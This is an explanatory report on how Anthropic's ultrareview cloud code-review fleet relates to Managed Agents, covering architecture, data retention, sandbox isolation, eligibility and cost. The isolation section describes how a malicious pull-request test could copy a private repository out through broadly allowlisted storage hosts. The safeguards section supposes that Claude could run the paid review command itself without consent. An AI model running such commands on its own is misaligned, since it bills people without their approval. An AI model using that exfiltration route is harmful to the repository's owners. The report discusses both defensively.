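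With this option, the customer's files as a whole stay inside its perimeter, as Anthropic promised in the launch post ("files and repositories don't leave"), but Anthropic still receives some of their contents. According to Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, tool inputs and outputs still go to the company because the model needs them. If Claude opens a file containing parseExpiry, its text goes to Anthropic and into the session log. The customer also has to get the code into the sandbox, since this option rejects the setting that normally attaches a GitHub repository, and has to do some of the work of protecting secrets. Anthropic tells customers to keep their main API key off the worker's machine, where an agent's tool calls could read it.

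On November 12, Anthropic started a private beta for companies that want to run the whole service themselves. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) explains that the customer runs the harness, sandboxes and credential storage, and keeps the session history in its own database. The customer can send model requests to Anthropic or through a cloud provider. Zero data retention can cover those requests if the customer already has it arranged with Anthropic.

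The newest option is on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models from different companies. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced the preview on December 2. Amazon's customers could already use Managed Agents through the Claude Platform on AWS, but Anthropic operates that platform and Amazon handles sign-in and billing. On Bedrock, Amazon operates the service. oaoage's *Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a Japanese summary of Amazon's notice, lists 14 regions and no separate charge for Managed Agents. Customers pay for the model and the Amazon resources their agents use.

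## Whether ultrareview runs on Managed Agents

Readers could reasonably assume that Anthropic built ultrareview on Managed Agents, because a fleet of reviewer agents needs much of what that service offers, such as sandboxes, stored session logs and crash recovery. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Ultrareview Docs 2026 04 19* (2026), a set of notes on the launch documentation, calls Managed Agents "the general-purpose hosted-agent class ultrareview builds on", but gives no source for this. Green Flag Digital's *what are claude managed agents* compares using Claude Code to using Google Docs, and building with Managed Agents to building Google Docs. The analogy explains who the products are for, but a reader could easily take it to mean that Anthropic built Claude Code with Managed Agents.

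Whether the claim is right depends on what "builds on" means. Ultrareview might be a client of Managed Agents, with each review running as a Managed Agents session and that service's harness running the review agents. Or the two products might have separate harnesses but share lower layers, such as servers, sandbox software or the session log database. They could also be separate systems that look alike because Anthropic solved the same problems twice.

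### What Anthropic has documented

Anthropic says ultrareview runs directly on a Claude Code cloud session. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, the same cloud environments serve sessions that people start on the web, in the terminal, in the mobile and desktop apps, through routines (tasks that Claude Code can run on a schedule) and through Claude Tag (an agent that people mention in the workplace chat program Slack). So ultrareview reuses an existing execution layer, but the documented one is Claude Code's own.

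An outage also suggests that several of these services share a dependency. IsDown's *issue affecting some claude code services* repeats an Anthropic notice that listed security reviews, code reviews, routines and some web sessions as degraded at the same time. The incident lasted 3.4 hours. The notice didn't mention Managed Agents or identify the faulty part, which might have been an ordinary component such as a database.

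No Anthropic statement found so far says that ultrareview runs on Managed Agents. The ultrareview guide doesn't mention the service, and neither the engineering article on Managed Agents nor two long interviews with the leaders of Anthropic's platform team connect the two. The engineering article comes closest when it calls Claude Code "an excellent harness" and explains that Managed Agents can accommodate harnesses like it, but that passage describes only what the service could run.

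This silence is weak evidence that ultrareview doesn't run on Managed Agents. Anthropic was trying to sell Managed Agents to developers when it released ultrareview, and using it for its own code reviewer would have been an obvious selling point. The evidence is only weak because companies often don't describe the internals of their products.

### The launch code from March 2026

Claude Code's leaked source shows more directly how ultrareview worked shortly before its release. Anthropic published the affected version, 2.1.88, on March 30, 2026, nine days before it launched Managed Agents. DeepLearning.AI's *Inside Claude Code* reports that the leak covered more than 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. All of it was client code, the part that developers install, so it shows which requests Claude Code sent to Anthropic's servers but not what the servers did with them.

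The file that launches ultrareview is in a public copy of Claude Code's leaked source on Tangled, a code hosting site. Anthropic confirmed the leak, but someone could have altered this copy.

When a user started a review, the code created a remote Claude Code session, labeled a CCR session in the comments (probably short for Claude Code Remote). The client either uploaded the repository or pointed the session at a pull request, then checked the session repeatedly until it could retrieve the findings. The session ran in an environment that Anthropic had reserved for code review under a fixed ID, so an organization didn't have to configure cloud sessions first. The developers noted that they had verified the ID's format in production, which suggests that some of the server side was already live.

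The file doesn't mention Managed Agents. This is only weak evidence that ultrareview doesn't run on the service, because Anthropic hadn't launched it yet and its engineers may have called it something else.

The client also sent settings for bughunter, the program that ran the fleet. In a comment, the developers contrasted this "lite" review with one started by a webhook, an automatic message from one service to another. GitHub can send a webhook when someone opens a pull request, so the other review was almost certainly Code Review. The two products seem to have started much the same bug-hunting program in different ways. That makes it more likely that they also verify bugs similarly, which Anthropic's user documentation does not settle.

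The settings fill in some of what the documentation omits, at least for March 2026.

| Setting | Default | Highest value the client accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in the fleet | 5 | 20 |
| Time for the search | 10 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Time for one agent | 600 seconds | 1,800 seconds |
| Time for the whole run | 22 minutes | 27 minutes |

Anthropic could change these values from its servers without releasing a new version of Claude Code. If a value was above the maximum, the client used the default, so a setting of 30 agents would have produced 5 agents rather than the maximum of 20. The time limit could be set no higher than 27 minutes because the client stopped waiting after 30, and the developers allowed about 3 minutes for combining the findings.

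These were settings for an unreleased product, and Anthropic may have changed them many times since, so a fleet today may not have five agents. The expected review time has changed from roughly 10 to 20 minutes in the March client to 5 to 10 minutes in Anthropic's October 2026 guide.

The comments also describe a bug in the early design. Unless the client sent its own settings, the script that ran the fleet stopped each agent after 120 seconds. That was too short for the verifiers, the agents that check suspected bugs. The script kept killing them partway through and the system kept restarting them, which the developers called "infinite respawn". They raised the limit to 600 seconds.

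So in March, dedicated agents did the verification, which often took more than two minutes. A verifier could spend that time running tests or reading a large codebase, so it's unclear from the comment what Anthropic means by "reproduced".

The bug also suggests that a script, which the client configured with environment variables, started the reviewers inside the cloud session. Managed Agents has its own way of running several agents in one session, with a thread for each. Anthropic could have run the script in the sandbox of a single Managed Agents session, but that would have left much of the service unused. It would also have put the reviewers' harnesses in the sandbox, an arrangement Anthropic's engineers had just spent considerable effort eliminating.

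### Two services at the same address

The best technical evidence for a connection is in another exposed file on Tangled. The code in that file handles remote sessions in general. It sends requests to an endpoint (an address) called `/v1/sessions`, and sends messages for a particular session to an address below it that ends in `/events`. Managed Agents has endpoints with the same names, according to *Sessions*, Anthropic's developer reference for the service.

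"Session" is a common word in software, so a similar name alone wouldn't mean much. But both endpoints are part of Anthropic's API, and engineers usually avoid giving unrelated systems the same path. They also have to tell the two kinds of request apart, which they do with a beta label, a short text attached to each request that identifies the preview feature it is for. The two kinds of request have different labels and differ in many other ways.

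| | Claude Code cloud sessions, client code of March 2026 | Managed Agents, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | `/v1/sessions` | `/v1/sessions` |
| Beta label | `ccr-byoc-2025-07-29` | `managed-agents-2026-04-01` |
| Sign-in | A claude.ai account | An API key |
| What defines a session | Code sources, a working folder, a model and instructions | A saved agent, an environment and attached resources |
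| Expected results | Can include git branches | Whatever the developer asks for |
| Possible states | Requires action, running, idle, archived | Running, idle, rescheduled, terminated |

The shared address and different labels don't show whether the same system handles both kinds of request. A server can use the label to send each request to separate software, but Anthropic could also have one system that accepts two formats.

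If the date in the Claude Code label is accurate, that format is about eight months older than the one for Managed Agents, and also predates the public release of cloud sessions in October 2025. Of the four concepts that Anthropic builds Managed Agents around, the older format already had environments, sessions and events. It lacked only the saved agent, and the model and instructions belong to each session instead. This overlap is about what one would expect if the same engineers designed both formats, or if Managed Agents grew out of the earlier API. It doesn't show that Anthropic later moved Claude Code onto the newer version.

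The sign-in requirements seem to separate the products more clearly. A developer who has only an API key can't run ultrareview, while Managed Agents is a service for developers with API keys. In the exposed code, ultrareview's restriction covered remote Claude Code sessions in general, and the error message said that an API key "is not sufficient".

This difference shows only how customers sign in. A company that builds a product on Managed Agents can let its customers sign in however it likes and then call Managed Agents with its own API key, and Anthropic could do the same. A comment in the launch code mentions a service key for billing reviews after the free ones, so the customer's sign-in wasn't the only credential involved.

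The prices don't show whether ultrareview runs on Managed Agents either. Ultrareview draws on usage credits, while Managed Agents charges for tokens and running time. If a 15-minute review ran on Managed Agents, the running-time charge would be 2 cents, which Anthropic could include in the review's price without anyone noticing.

Both products are also unavailable to organizations that use zero data retention or Anthropic's HIPAA configuration. But separate systems could easily have the same restriction, because any service that keeps a record of its sessions would have trouble promising to keep no data.

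### Where the harness runs

In Managed Agents, the harness runs outside the sandbox and calls the sandbox only when Claude needs a tool. In a Claude Code cloud session, Claude Code is the harness, and it seems to run inside the virtual machine with the code.

One sign of this is that, in the exposed client, sending a message to a remote session could mean waiting for a "CCR worker" to be ready. The developers had observed a normal wait of about 2.6 seconds, but the client allowed 30 seconds in case a container was still starting. In Managed Agents, the model can start thinking before a container is ready.

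The documentation for hosted cloud sessions is also consistent with the harness running inside the machine. Users can provide a setup script that runs in the new machine before Claude Code launches. If a user turns off the machine's network access, Anthropic keeps Claude Code's connection to the Anthropic API open. The harness would need this exception to reach the model only if it ran inside the machine.

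Self-hosting makes the difference clearer. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* announced that companies could run cloud sessions on their own machines. The customer operates a program called a runner, which starts a Claude Code process for each session. According to *Self-hosted environments*, Anthropic still stores the transcripts and runs the control plane, the software that queues sessions and assigns them to runners.

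With a self-hosted sandbox in Managed Agents, Anthropic keeps the harness and moves only the execution of tools.

Suppose a bank uses both products to look for bugs in parseExpiry, the function that mishandles garbled dates. With Managed Agents, the harness on Anthropic's servers requests the file, and the bank's worker reads it and returns the text. With Claude Code, a complete copy of the program runs inside the bank and opens the file itself. By default, the text goes to Anthropic in both cases.

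The difference matters when the bank's machine crashes. In Managed Agents, the harness keeps running and can treat the crash as a failed tool call, whereas in Claude Code the harness stops when the machine does. Anthropic's control plane detects that the runner has not checked in for about 60 seconds, and may then take several minutes or longer to requeue the session. Another runner can pick it up, but any turn in progress is lost.

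This is good evidence that cloud sessions weren't simply Managed Agents sessions in late 2026. If they had been, Anthropic would have had little reason to build a second way to self-host them, with the boundary in a different place. Managed Agents also had vaults for credentials from the start, while in July 2026 Anthropic still warned users not to put API keys in cloud environments, because they had no dedicated secrets store.

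This is limited evidence about ultrareview in particular. The self-hosting guide lists the sessions that can run on a customer's machines, and ultrareview isn't among them. Code Review and Claude Security, Anthropic's service for finding security flaws, can't run there yet either. Anthropic might use a special arrangement for reviews, although it describes ultrareview as an ordinary cloud session and the March code treated it as one.

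The contrast has also become less sharp. Since November, some companies have been able to run the entire Managed Agents service themselves, including the harness. But those companies also keep the session history, whereas Claude Code's self-hosting leaves it with Anthropic.

We can infer little from this about the layers underneath. Both services could, for example, use machines from the same pool. Anthropic describes a hosted cloud session as a virtual machine, and the Managed Agents documentation describes a container, but engineers often run containers inside virtual machines. The exposed Claude Code client also used the word "container" for cloud sessions.

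Claude Code's cloud sessions appear to work much like the first version of Managed Agents, which kept the harness and sandbox in one container and which Anthropic's engineers have since replaced. The two systems may be closely related, though Anthropic hasn't confirmed this.

### What the platform's leaders have said

Angela Jiang and Katelyn Lesse have talked publicly about how much Anthropic's products share. Every, the company behind the podcast *AI & I*, introduces Jiang as head of product for the Claude platform and Lesse as the platform's head of engineering. Their remarks are the best evidence for shared infrastructure, but it is easy to read too much into them.

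In a May 8, 2026 episode, host Dan Shipper worried that new features would reach Claude Code before Managed Agents. StationLM's transcript of the episode, *The Secrets of Claude's Platform From the Team Who Built It* (2026), records the reply that "all of our first party products are built directly on the same platform". It doesn't label the speakers, but tomwong001's *Code with Claude*, a listener's notes on the interview, attributes the reply to Lesse.

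Lesse uses "platform" to mean much more than Managed Agents, so the word doesn't settle whether ultrareview runs on Managed Agents. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Anthropic’s Katelyn Lesse & Angela Jiang*, Lesse said that the platform team provides Anthropic's public APIs and also runs its internal product infrastructure, "the layer that our apps build on top of internally". When Lesse joined about a year earlier, the public platform was "basically just the Messages API", through which a program sends text to Claude and gets a reply. Managed Agents also uses that API. Two products can therefore be on the same platform and have nothing in common beyond the model.

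In the same interview, Jiang divided the platform into knowledge, execution and coordination layers, and named Managed Agents as the main product in the execution layer. An internal team could use the knowledge layer and bring its own harness, as some of Anthropic's customers do.

Lesse also predicted on *AI & I* that there would be "less and less divergence" over time between what was available in Managed Agents, Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which "might sit on top of the same infrastructure". This implies that the products still differed in May, several weeks after Anthropic released ultrareview, but that Anthropic intended to bring them closer together.

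The episode also explains why Anthropic made Managed Agents. Its teams had built several products that ran agents in the cloud, setting up the infrastructure again each time, and eventually decided to build it once, for themselves and for customers. Claude Code on the web was presumably one of those earlier products, since it came out well before Managed Agents. If so, it first ran on different infrastructure. But Anthropic would have good reason to move its older products onto Managed Agents, so that it doesn't have to maintain several versions of the same infrastructure, and it could do so without users seeing any change.

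In the Sequoia interview, Lesse said the common problems were creating secure sandboxes and storing transcripts so that a session can resume. Lesse said the team had put together infrastructure for customers like what it kept setting up for its own products. This best fits the possibility that ultrareview and Managed Agents share lower layers, although "the same infrastructure" could mean either the same running system or another copy of the same design.

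Claude Tag appears on both sides. It can use the same cloud environments as other Claude Code sessions, and Lesse called it a packaging of components that anyone could use to build something similar. Jiang said customers could build such an agent with Anthropic's APIs if they did the experimenting themselves. Neither statement establishes that Claude Tag runs on Managed Agents, and Jiang's is about what the APIs can do.

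A later outage provides little evidence either way. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors on Claude Code and Claude Cowork* (2026) reproduces a status notice from August 28 about a fault that affected Cowork and Claude Code on the web for about three hours. Some sessions failed to start or disconnected partway through a task. Anthropic attributed the fault to an outside cloud provider, so both products evidently depended on that provider. Anthropic didn't list Managed Agents among the affected products. Managed Agents may have used different servers, or it may have used the same ones and recovered well enough that Anthropic didn't list it, since its harnesses can replace a failed sandbox.

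### The most likely arrangement

Ultrareview very probably did not run on Managed Agents when Anthropic released it on April 16. Seventeen days earlier, the Claude Code client created remote sessions through an older API, and a script ran the review agents inside those sessions. Anthropic could have rebuilt this system before the release, but it had little time and no obvious need to.

It probably isn't a client now, either. The November documentation still describes Claude Code as a complete program running next to the code, and Anthropic still describes ultrareview as one of Claude Code's cloud sessions. The evidence is weaker than for the launch version because there is no recent client code to compare, and Anthropic rewrites its harnesses so often that the design may have changed in eight months.

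Ultrareview and Managed Agents seem more likely to share some lower layers than to be completely separate. The same platform team is responsible for the public service and for the infrastructure under Anthropic's own products, the APIs look related, and Lesse expected the products to converge. Which layers they share is still a guess. They could include the sandboxes and the session database, or only the servers and the connection to the model.

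A developer could learn a little more by checking which beta label a current version of Claude Code sends when it starts a review. The Managed Agents label would be strong evidence that ultrareview now uses Managed Agents. The old label would show only that Claude Code's side hadn't changed, because Anthropic can replace the system behind an API without changing the API.

Until Anthropic explains how ultrareview runs, developers shouldn't expect it to have the features of Managed Agents. The credential vaults, faster start and ability to survive a sandbox failure all depend on a harness that runs outside the sandbox. If the machine fails ten minutes into an ultrareview, the reviewers may well fail too.

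## What changes between a local session and a cloud fleet

Ultrareview moves a code review off the developer's machine and gives it to many agents. Anthropic sells the two changes together, but a developer can use either one alone. Most of ultrareview's advantages and drawbacks come from one or the other, not both.

A developer can already use several agents in a local session. Claude Code can start subagents, each of which handles part of a job in its own context window and reports back. It also has an experimental feature, agent teams, in which several Claude Code instances coordinate on a task. According to Anthropic, subagents work the same way in cloud sessions, and developers can turn on agent teams there too.

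A cloud session can also run a single agent. For example, `claude --cloud "Fix the flaky test in auth.spec.ts"` gives one agent one task on a remote machine. Three such commands start three independent sessions rather than a fleet working on one review.

| | On the developer's machine | In Anthropic's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | An ordinary Claude Code session | A task started with `claude --cloud` |
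| Several agents | Subagents, agent teams or a scripted workflow | Ultrareview, Code Review, or a cloud session with subagents |

### A fleet on a laptop

alexop.dev's *I Rebuilt Cloudflare's AI Code Review in a 250-Line Workflow* describes a local fleet that resembles ultrareview. One agent maps the repository and decides which reviewers it needs. Specialists then look for problems in areas such as security, performance and tests. Each serious finding goes to a separate verifier, which runs on a stronger model and has instructions to assume that the finding is wrong. A last agent merges duplicates and writes the review.

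In the workflow's first version, one agent judged all the findings together and kept all 43, which the developer called "verification theater". The developer then gave each finding its own verifier, and the workflow dropped 14 as false positives. This is one developer's experience, and nobody independently checked whether those 14 were really false, but it shows that parallel reviewers and a second check can run from a laptop.

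The developer also has to maintain the workflow. If the stronger model is overloaded, a verifier returns nothing and its finding disappears. Ultrareview's users don't have to write or repair any of this, which may matter more to them than where the agents run.

### Speed and machine load

The model runs on remote servers in both cases, so the load on a laptop comes mainly from the commands that local agents run, such as tests and builds. If five local agents each start a test suite that needs 3 GB of memory, the suites need 15 GB in total, which would make many laptops very slow.

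Moving those agents to the cloud frees the laptop but doesn't remove the limit. Anthropic gives a cloud session roughly 4 virtual processors, 16 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk. The March client ran a whole fleet in one session. If ultrareview still does this on a standard machine, the five test suites would barely fit. A powerful workstation might well have more computing power than the cloud session.

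A local /code-review takes seconds to a few minutes, while ultrareview takes 5 to 15 minutes. Ultrareview is probably slower partly because it has to upload the code and start a machine, and partly because it does more work. But a review that uses many agents can still be fast. The internet company Cloudflare uses up to seven specialist reviewers on each change in its own system, and its median review takes 3 minutes 39 seconds, according to alexop.dev. Cloudflare reviews every change, including small ones, so its typical change is probably easier to review than the ones people send to ultrareview.

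Developers can keep working during an ultrareview, so ten minutes in the background may bother them less than two minutes of waiting. The agents work on a fixed copy of the code, so the developer's edits in the meantime don't affect the review, but a finding about line 120 may arrive after that line has moved or been deleted. Local agents read the live files instead, so they could see a half-finished edit.

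### Context and tools

A local /code-review runs in the developer's session, where Claude may already have the conversation that produced the code. Suppose the developer and Claude agreed earlier that parseExpiry should return 0 for a garbled date, because the rest of the program treats 0 as long expired. A reviewer with that conversation won't question the choice unnecessarily, but if the agreement was a mistake, it is more likely to repeat it.

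Ultrareview's agents seem to start without the conversation. Claude Code uploads the repository, and its command-line program can't move a terminal session to the cloud. The agents have to judge parseExpiry from the code, which makes them more independent but more likely to report something the developer did on purpose. The local Claude can then compare their findings with the conversation.

A developer can get an independent review on a laptop by starting a new session or giving the review to a subagent, so independence alone isn't a good reason to pay for the cloud.

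The available tools differ more. A cloud session starts with the repository on a standard machine, so it has what the team has committed but not what a developer has set up personally.

| What a review might need | Available in a hosted cloud session? |
|---|---|
| Instructions, skills and settings committed to the repository | Yes |
| The developer's personal instructions, skills and settings | No |
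| MCP servers listed in the repository | Yes, if the network rules allow it |
| MCP servers the developer added only for themselves | No |
| PostgreSQL, Redis and Docker | Yes, but Claude has to start them |
| Sign-in through a browser, such as Amazon's single sign-on | No |

Developers can remove some of these differences with a setup script that installs missing software before Claude Code starts. The standard machine doesn't include the .NET development kit, for example.

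Such a script may not help with ultrareview. In March the client sent reviews to an environment Anthropic had reserved for them, not to one the developer had configured. If that is still true, an agent reviewing .NET code would have to install the kit during the run or check its findings only by reading the code. A team with an unusual setup can find out by using one free run on a branch with a known bug that only the tests reveal.

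### Closing the laptop

Local agents normally stop when the developer closes the laptop, but a cloud session keeps running, and the developer can check on it from a phone.

For ultrareview, this protects the search more than the delivery of results, because Claude Code won't post the findings to GitHub if the developer has closed the session that requested them.

Anthropic also stops a cloud session and takes back its machine after a period of inactivity. If the developer reopens the session, they get a new machine with the conversation restored, but any subagents and commands that were still running are gone, so background work evidently doesn't always prevent a shutdown. Anthropic promises to restore only the conversation, so it's safest to have Claude push its changes to GitHub before leaving a session idle.

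This matters most for long jobs in ordinary cloud sessions. It matters less for an ultrareview, which is short and never idle, and whose findings Anthropic stores outside the machine. On a laptop, the files stay on the disk however long the developer is away.

### What reaches Anthropic

The files Claude opens and the test output it reads go to the company that runs the model, so running a session locally doesn't keep code private. With a Claude subscription, that company is Anthropic.

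How long Anthropic keeps this data depends more on the account than on where the agents run. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* confirms that the company already retains Claude Code inputs and outputs for consumer plans, such as Pro and Max. When a user deletes a conversation, Anthropic removes it from its back-end systems within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. If a user lets Anthropic train on their data, the retention period is five years, which Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) also applies to coding sessions.

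For business customers, Anthropic deletes most API data within 30 days but keeps coding sessions in products where customers can return to them. Organizations can also retrieve records of their members' activity through Anthropic's Compliance API. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, local Claude Code transcripts available through it are kept for six years unless the organization has set its own period.

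A cloud session gives Anthropic more.

| | Local session | Ultrareview |
|---|---|---|
| Code that Anthropic receives | The parts that Claude reads | The repository, in many cases with its full history |
| Where the working copy is | The developer's disk | A virtual machine at Anthropic |
| GitHub access | Credentials on the developer's machine | For pull requests, a connection stored with the Claude account |
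| Who could open the session online | Nobody, unless the developer turns on remote access | The account holder, and others if the account holder shares it |

An older version of Anthropic's *Data policies* says that Anthropic automatically deletes the cloud machine's copy of the repository when the session ends. The session record follows the same account-type rules as the record of a local session, so moving a review to the cloud shouldn't change whether Anthropic may train on it. Anthropic says that deleting the session removes its event data permanently.

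If a developer connects GitHub with the `/web-setup` command, Claude Code sends their GitHub token to Anthropic, which stores it encrypted until the developer disconnects. The developer's cloud sessions can use it for every repository the token can reach. Connecting through the browser instead limits sessions to private repositories where someone has installed Anthropic's GitHub app. Disconnecting removes the token from Anthropic's storage, but the token still works on GitHub until the developer revokes it there.

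Sharing is another risk that a local session doesn't have. On Pro and Max, a user can make a cloud session visible to anyone signed in to claude.ai, and by default Anthropic doesn't check whether viewers have access to the repository. On Team and Enterprise, users can share sessions only within their organization, and the repository check is on by default. A session may contain private code or a password an agent found, so it's worth reading before sharing.

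### Isolation and its gaps

Running a review in the cloud gives Anthropic more data but puts the developer's machine at less risk. Suppose a stranger opens a pull request with a test that searches the disk for passwords. If a local agent runs the test outside a sandbox, the test can read whatever the developer's account can read, perhaps including keys for the company's servers. In the cloud, the same test runs in a virtual machine that contains little besides a copy of the repository.

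Anthropic keeps the real GitHub token outside the machine. To limit the damage further, it lets an agent push only to the session's current branch and use GitHub's API only for repositories attached to the session. A second proxy filters other traffic and records the name of each host the agent contacts.

However, the default list of approved sites is broad. It includes Google's main storage address and every address under amazonaws.com. Anyone can rent storage at these addresses, including an attacker, so a malicious test could try to copy a private repository into the attacker's storage while contacting only approved sites. The filter might catch this, but Anthropic doesn't describe what the filter blocks. The record of host names would help mainly after the data had been copied.

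Developers can choose a stricter list for their own cloud environments, or turn off network access. Even then, Claude Code can reach Anthropic's API, and Anthropic acknowledges that data could leave the machine that way. It is uncertain whether a developer's network settings or setup scripts apply to ultrareview.

The cloud is clearly safer for reviewing a stranger's change to a public project, because the code is already public and the review runs away from the secrets on the developer's laptop. The choice is less obvious for private code, because a developer who trusts everyone on the team gains little from the isolation and has to upload the whole repository to get it. Running Claude Code in a local container is a reasonable compromise, though someone has to set it up.

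### Who can't use ultrareview

Anthropic excludes several groups of customers from ultrareview, mostly because of where a cloud session stores data.

| Customer | Likely reason | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations with zero data retention | A cloud session has to store prompts and responses | Run a local review |
| Organizations with the HIPAA configuration | Anthropic's health-data agreement can cover local Claude Code, but not cloud sessions | Run a local review |
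| Organizations that manage their own encryption keys | Anthropic gives no reason | Run a local review |
| Users of Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry | The session runs at Anthropic and needs a claude.ai account | Run a local review through their provider |
| Developers signed in only with an API key | The session needs a claude.ai account | Sign in with an account, if they have one |

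The difference is clearest under zero data retention. According to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, the company blocks features that have to store prompts or responses. It blocks them on its servers, so changing a setting in Claude Code won't enable them. Even with local work, Anthropic may keep a session for up to two years if it flags the session for a policy violation.

Organizations that handle health records need to check which product their agreement covers. Anthropic's HIPAA terms for its API don't include Claude Code. An Enterprise organization can bring the local program under its agreement after applying a separate configuration, but ultrareview isn't available under either arrangement.

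Some eligible organizations accept connections to their Claude account only from their own internet addresses. Cloud sessions connect from Anthropic's addresses, so they all fail with a sign-in error, and so does Code Review. The organization has to ask Anthropic's support team for an exemption.

### Why the November change doesn't help

In November 2026, Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a new form of zero data retention. At first, it seems this might let more organizations use ultrareview.

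Under the older arrangement, Anthropic's safety systems check each request separately, so they can miss an attack spread over many requests that each look harmless. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, explains that EFS keeps the prompts and responses in cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's keys. To catch such attacks, automated systems look for patterns across the stored conversations and report any they find to the customer. Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations.

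The main benefit is access to newer models. Anthropic requires at least 30 days' data retention for the most capable ones, including Claude Fable 5.2, so customers ordinarily can't use them with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes an exception for eligible customers until they can move to EFS.

Ultrareview was still unavailable to every organization with zero data retention in late November, according to Anthropic's documentation. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) listed Claude Code among the products that EFS would support, but Pogorelec names only the Claude Platform and cloud providers' services as available in the beta. Anthropic says the hosted version of Managed Agents doesn't run sessions under EFS.

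This makes sense because EFS changes only where safety monitoring data is stored. A hosted session also needs a working copy of the repository and a record that lets it continue, and Anthropic keeps both on its servers. When EFS reaches Claude Code, it may cover only local sessions.

Anthropic also doesn't let organizations with zero data retention host cloud sessions on their own machines, and ultrareview doesn't run there anyway. An organization that needs zero data retention but wants several reviewers is probably best off with local subagents, because its zero-retention arrangement covers each call to the model, however many agents it runs.

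### What a month of reviews costs

Pro, Max and Ultra subscribers get a one-time allowance of three free ultrareviews per account. After that, a review typically costs $5 to $25 in usage credits, depending on the size of the change. Anthropic lists no free runs for Team or Enterprise.

Forty fleet reviews in a month, or about two per working day, would cost a developer between $200 and $1,000. In the first month, three free runs would reduce this to between $185 and $925. If only five of the 40 changes are risky enough to justify a fleet, the developer could pay $25 to $125 for those five and review the other 35 locally.

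Those prices are small next to the cost of a serious bug. If a developer's time costs $100 an hour, a review costs as much as 3 to 15 minutes of it. But the developer also has to read the findings, and checking a few false positives could easily take longer than that.

A local /code-review has no separate price but counts toward the subscription's normal usage, so a long review leaves less of the allowance for other work. A local fleet uses the allowance faster because every agent has to read some of the code.

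The cloud machine doesn't seem to account for ultrareview's price. An ordinary cloud session counts toward the subscription's normal usage, and Anthropic doesn't charge separately for the machine. A developer who just wants a review to continue after they close their laptop could have a single agent run it in a cloud session, at no extra charge within the plan's limits.

Companies can also build their own review systems. Cloudflare's reviews cost an average of $1.19 each, according to alexop.dev, so 40 would cost about $48. That average includes reviews of many small changes and presumably leaves out the cost of the engineers who built and run the system. A company as large as Cloudflare can spread that cost over more than 100,000 reviews a month, but a small team can't.

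A free run is used up once the cloud session starts, even if the review then fails. For a paid review, Anthropic charges only for the part that ran. If a $20 review fails halfway, the developer might pay around $10 and get no findings.

### What a person still decides

According to Anthropic, Claude doesn't start an ultrareview on its own. Paid reviews require usage credits, which the account holder or organization must have turned on. Once per conversation, Claude Code asks for permission to bill them, so for a second paid review it shows the estimate again without asking again.

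The safeguard is weaker for scripts, because running `claude ultrareview` counts as consent to the charge and no dialog appears. Claude can run terminal commands, so it could in principle run this one. Claude Code blocks reviews of a whole repository when Claude runs the command instead of a person, but Anthropic doesn't mention a similar block for ordinary reviews. A team worried about the bill could forbid the command in Claude Code's permission settings.

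The developer decides separately for each run whether to publish the findings on the pull request. Adding `--post` to the command only preselects that option in the launch dialog, but in a script, `claude ultrareview 1234 --post` publishes the findings without asking for confirmation.

The findings appear as one comment from the developer's own GitHub account, with a note that Claude Code generated it. Colleagues may reasonably assume the developer has read the comment, but Claude Code posts it as soon as the findings arrive. On some teams, the comment could also trigger automated systems, such as one that deploys software. Anthropic warns about this risk for another feature that comments from a user's account, and the same caution seems sensible here.

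The comment isn't a GitHub review or an approval, so an ultrareview with no findings doesn't satisfy a project's rule that a colleague must approve a change before it's merged. Ultrareview's agents only look for bugs, so someone still has to decide whether the change is a good idea, including whether anyone needs it.

### When each makes sense

Local review is the better default while code is still changing. It's quick and has no separate charge, so the developer can run it after every few edits. Only local review can use a company's internal test systems or the conversation that produced the code. Anthropic recommends it for fast feedback, even though the company earns more from cloud review.

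Ultrareview makes most sense just before merging a large or risky change, such as the rewritten login system. By then the code has mostly stopped changing, a ten-minute wait does little harm, and a missed bug could cost far more than $25. The review is more useful if the tests run on a standard Linux machine, because the agents can then check possible bugs by running code, but it helps less when most of the risk is in how the change interacts with systems the sandbox can't reach.

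Ultrareview combines a cloud session with several independent review agents, and some developers need only one of these. Someone with a slow laptop or untrusted code may just need a cloud session with one agent. Someone who wants several independent opinions but can't upload the repository can run subagents locally. Paying for ultrareview is easiest to justify when a developer wants both and doesn't want to build the review process themselves, provided the extra agents find more bugs.

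## What figures from real use show

Anthropic hasn't published ultrareview's detection rate (the share of the bugs in a change that the fleet finds) or its false-positive rate (the share of reported bugs that aren't real). In its user guide, Anthropic promises "higher signal" and "broader coverage" than a local review, which amounts to a claim about both rates. Boris gave a figure of 99% but didn't say how he arrived at it.

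The closest evidence comes from Code Review and from the process the Claude Code team uses on its own code. Like ultrareview, both search in parallel and run a second check, but their results may not apply to ultrareview, even if the systems share most of their code. For example, Code Review usually takes longer, so its agents may get more time with each change.

### Code Review's results in March 2026

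When it launched Code Review, Anthropic published some results from its own use of the service.

| Result | Out of what | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 54% got substantive comments, up from 16% | Anthropic's pull requests | Whether the comments were right |
| 84% got findings, with an average of 7.5 | Pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines | How many bugs the agents missed |
| 31% got findings, with an average of 0.5 | Pull requests with fewer than 50 changed lines | How many bugs the agents missed |
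| Engineers marked less than 1% incorrect | Findings | Whether anyone checked the others |
| About 20 minutes on average | Reviews | How much the time varies |
| $15 to $25 on average | Reviews | The cost of a pull request that gets several reviews |

Of these results, the rise from 16% to 54% is probably the least informative about bugs. Code Review writes comments itself, so turning it on could raise the share of pull requests with substantive comments even if many of its comments were wrong. Anthropic didn't define "substantive" or separate the agents' comments from people's. The other 46% of pull requests may have had no problems, or they may have had bugs that everyone missed.

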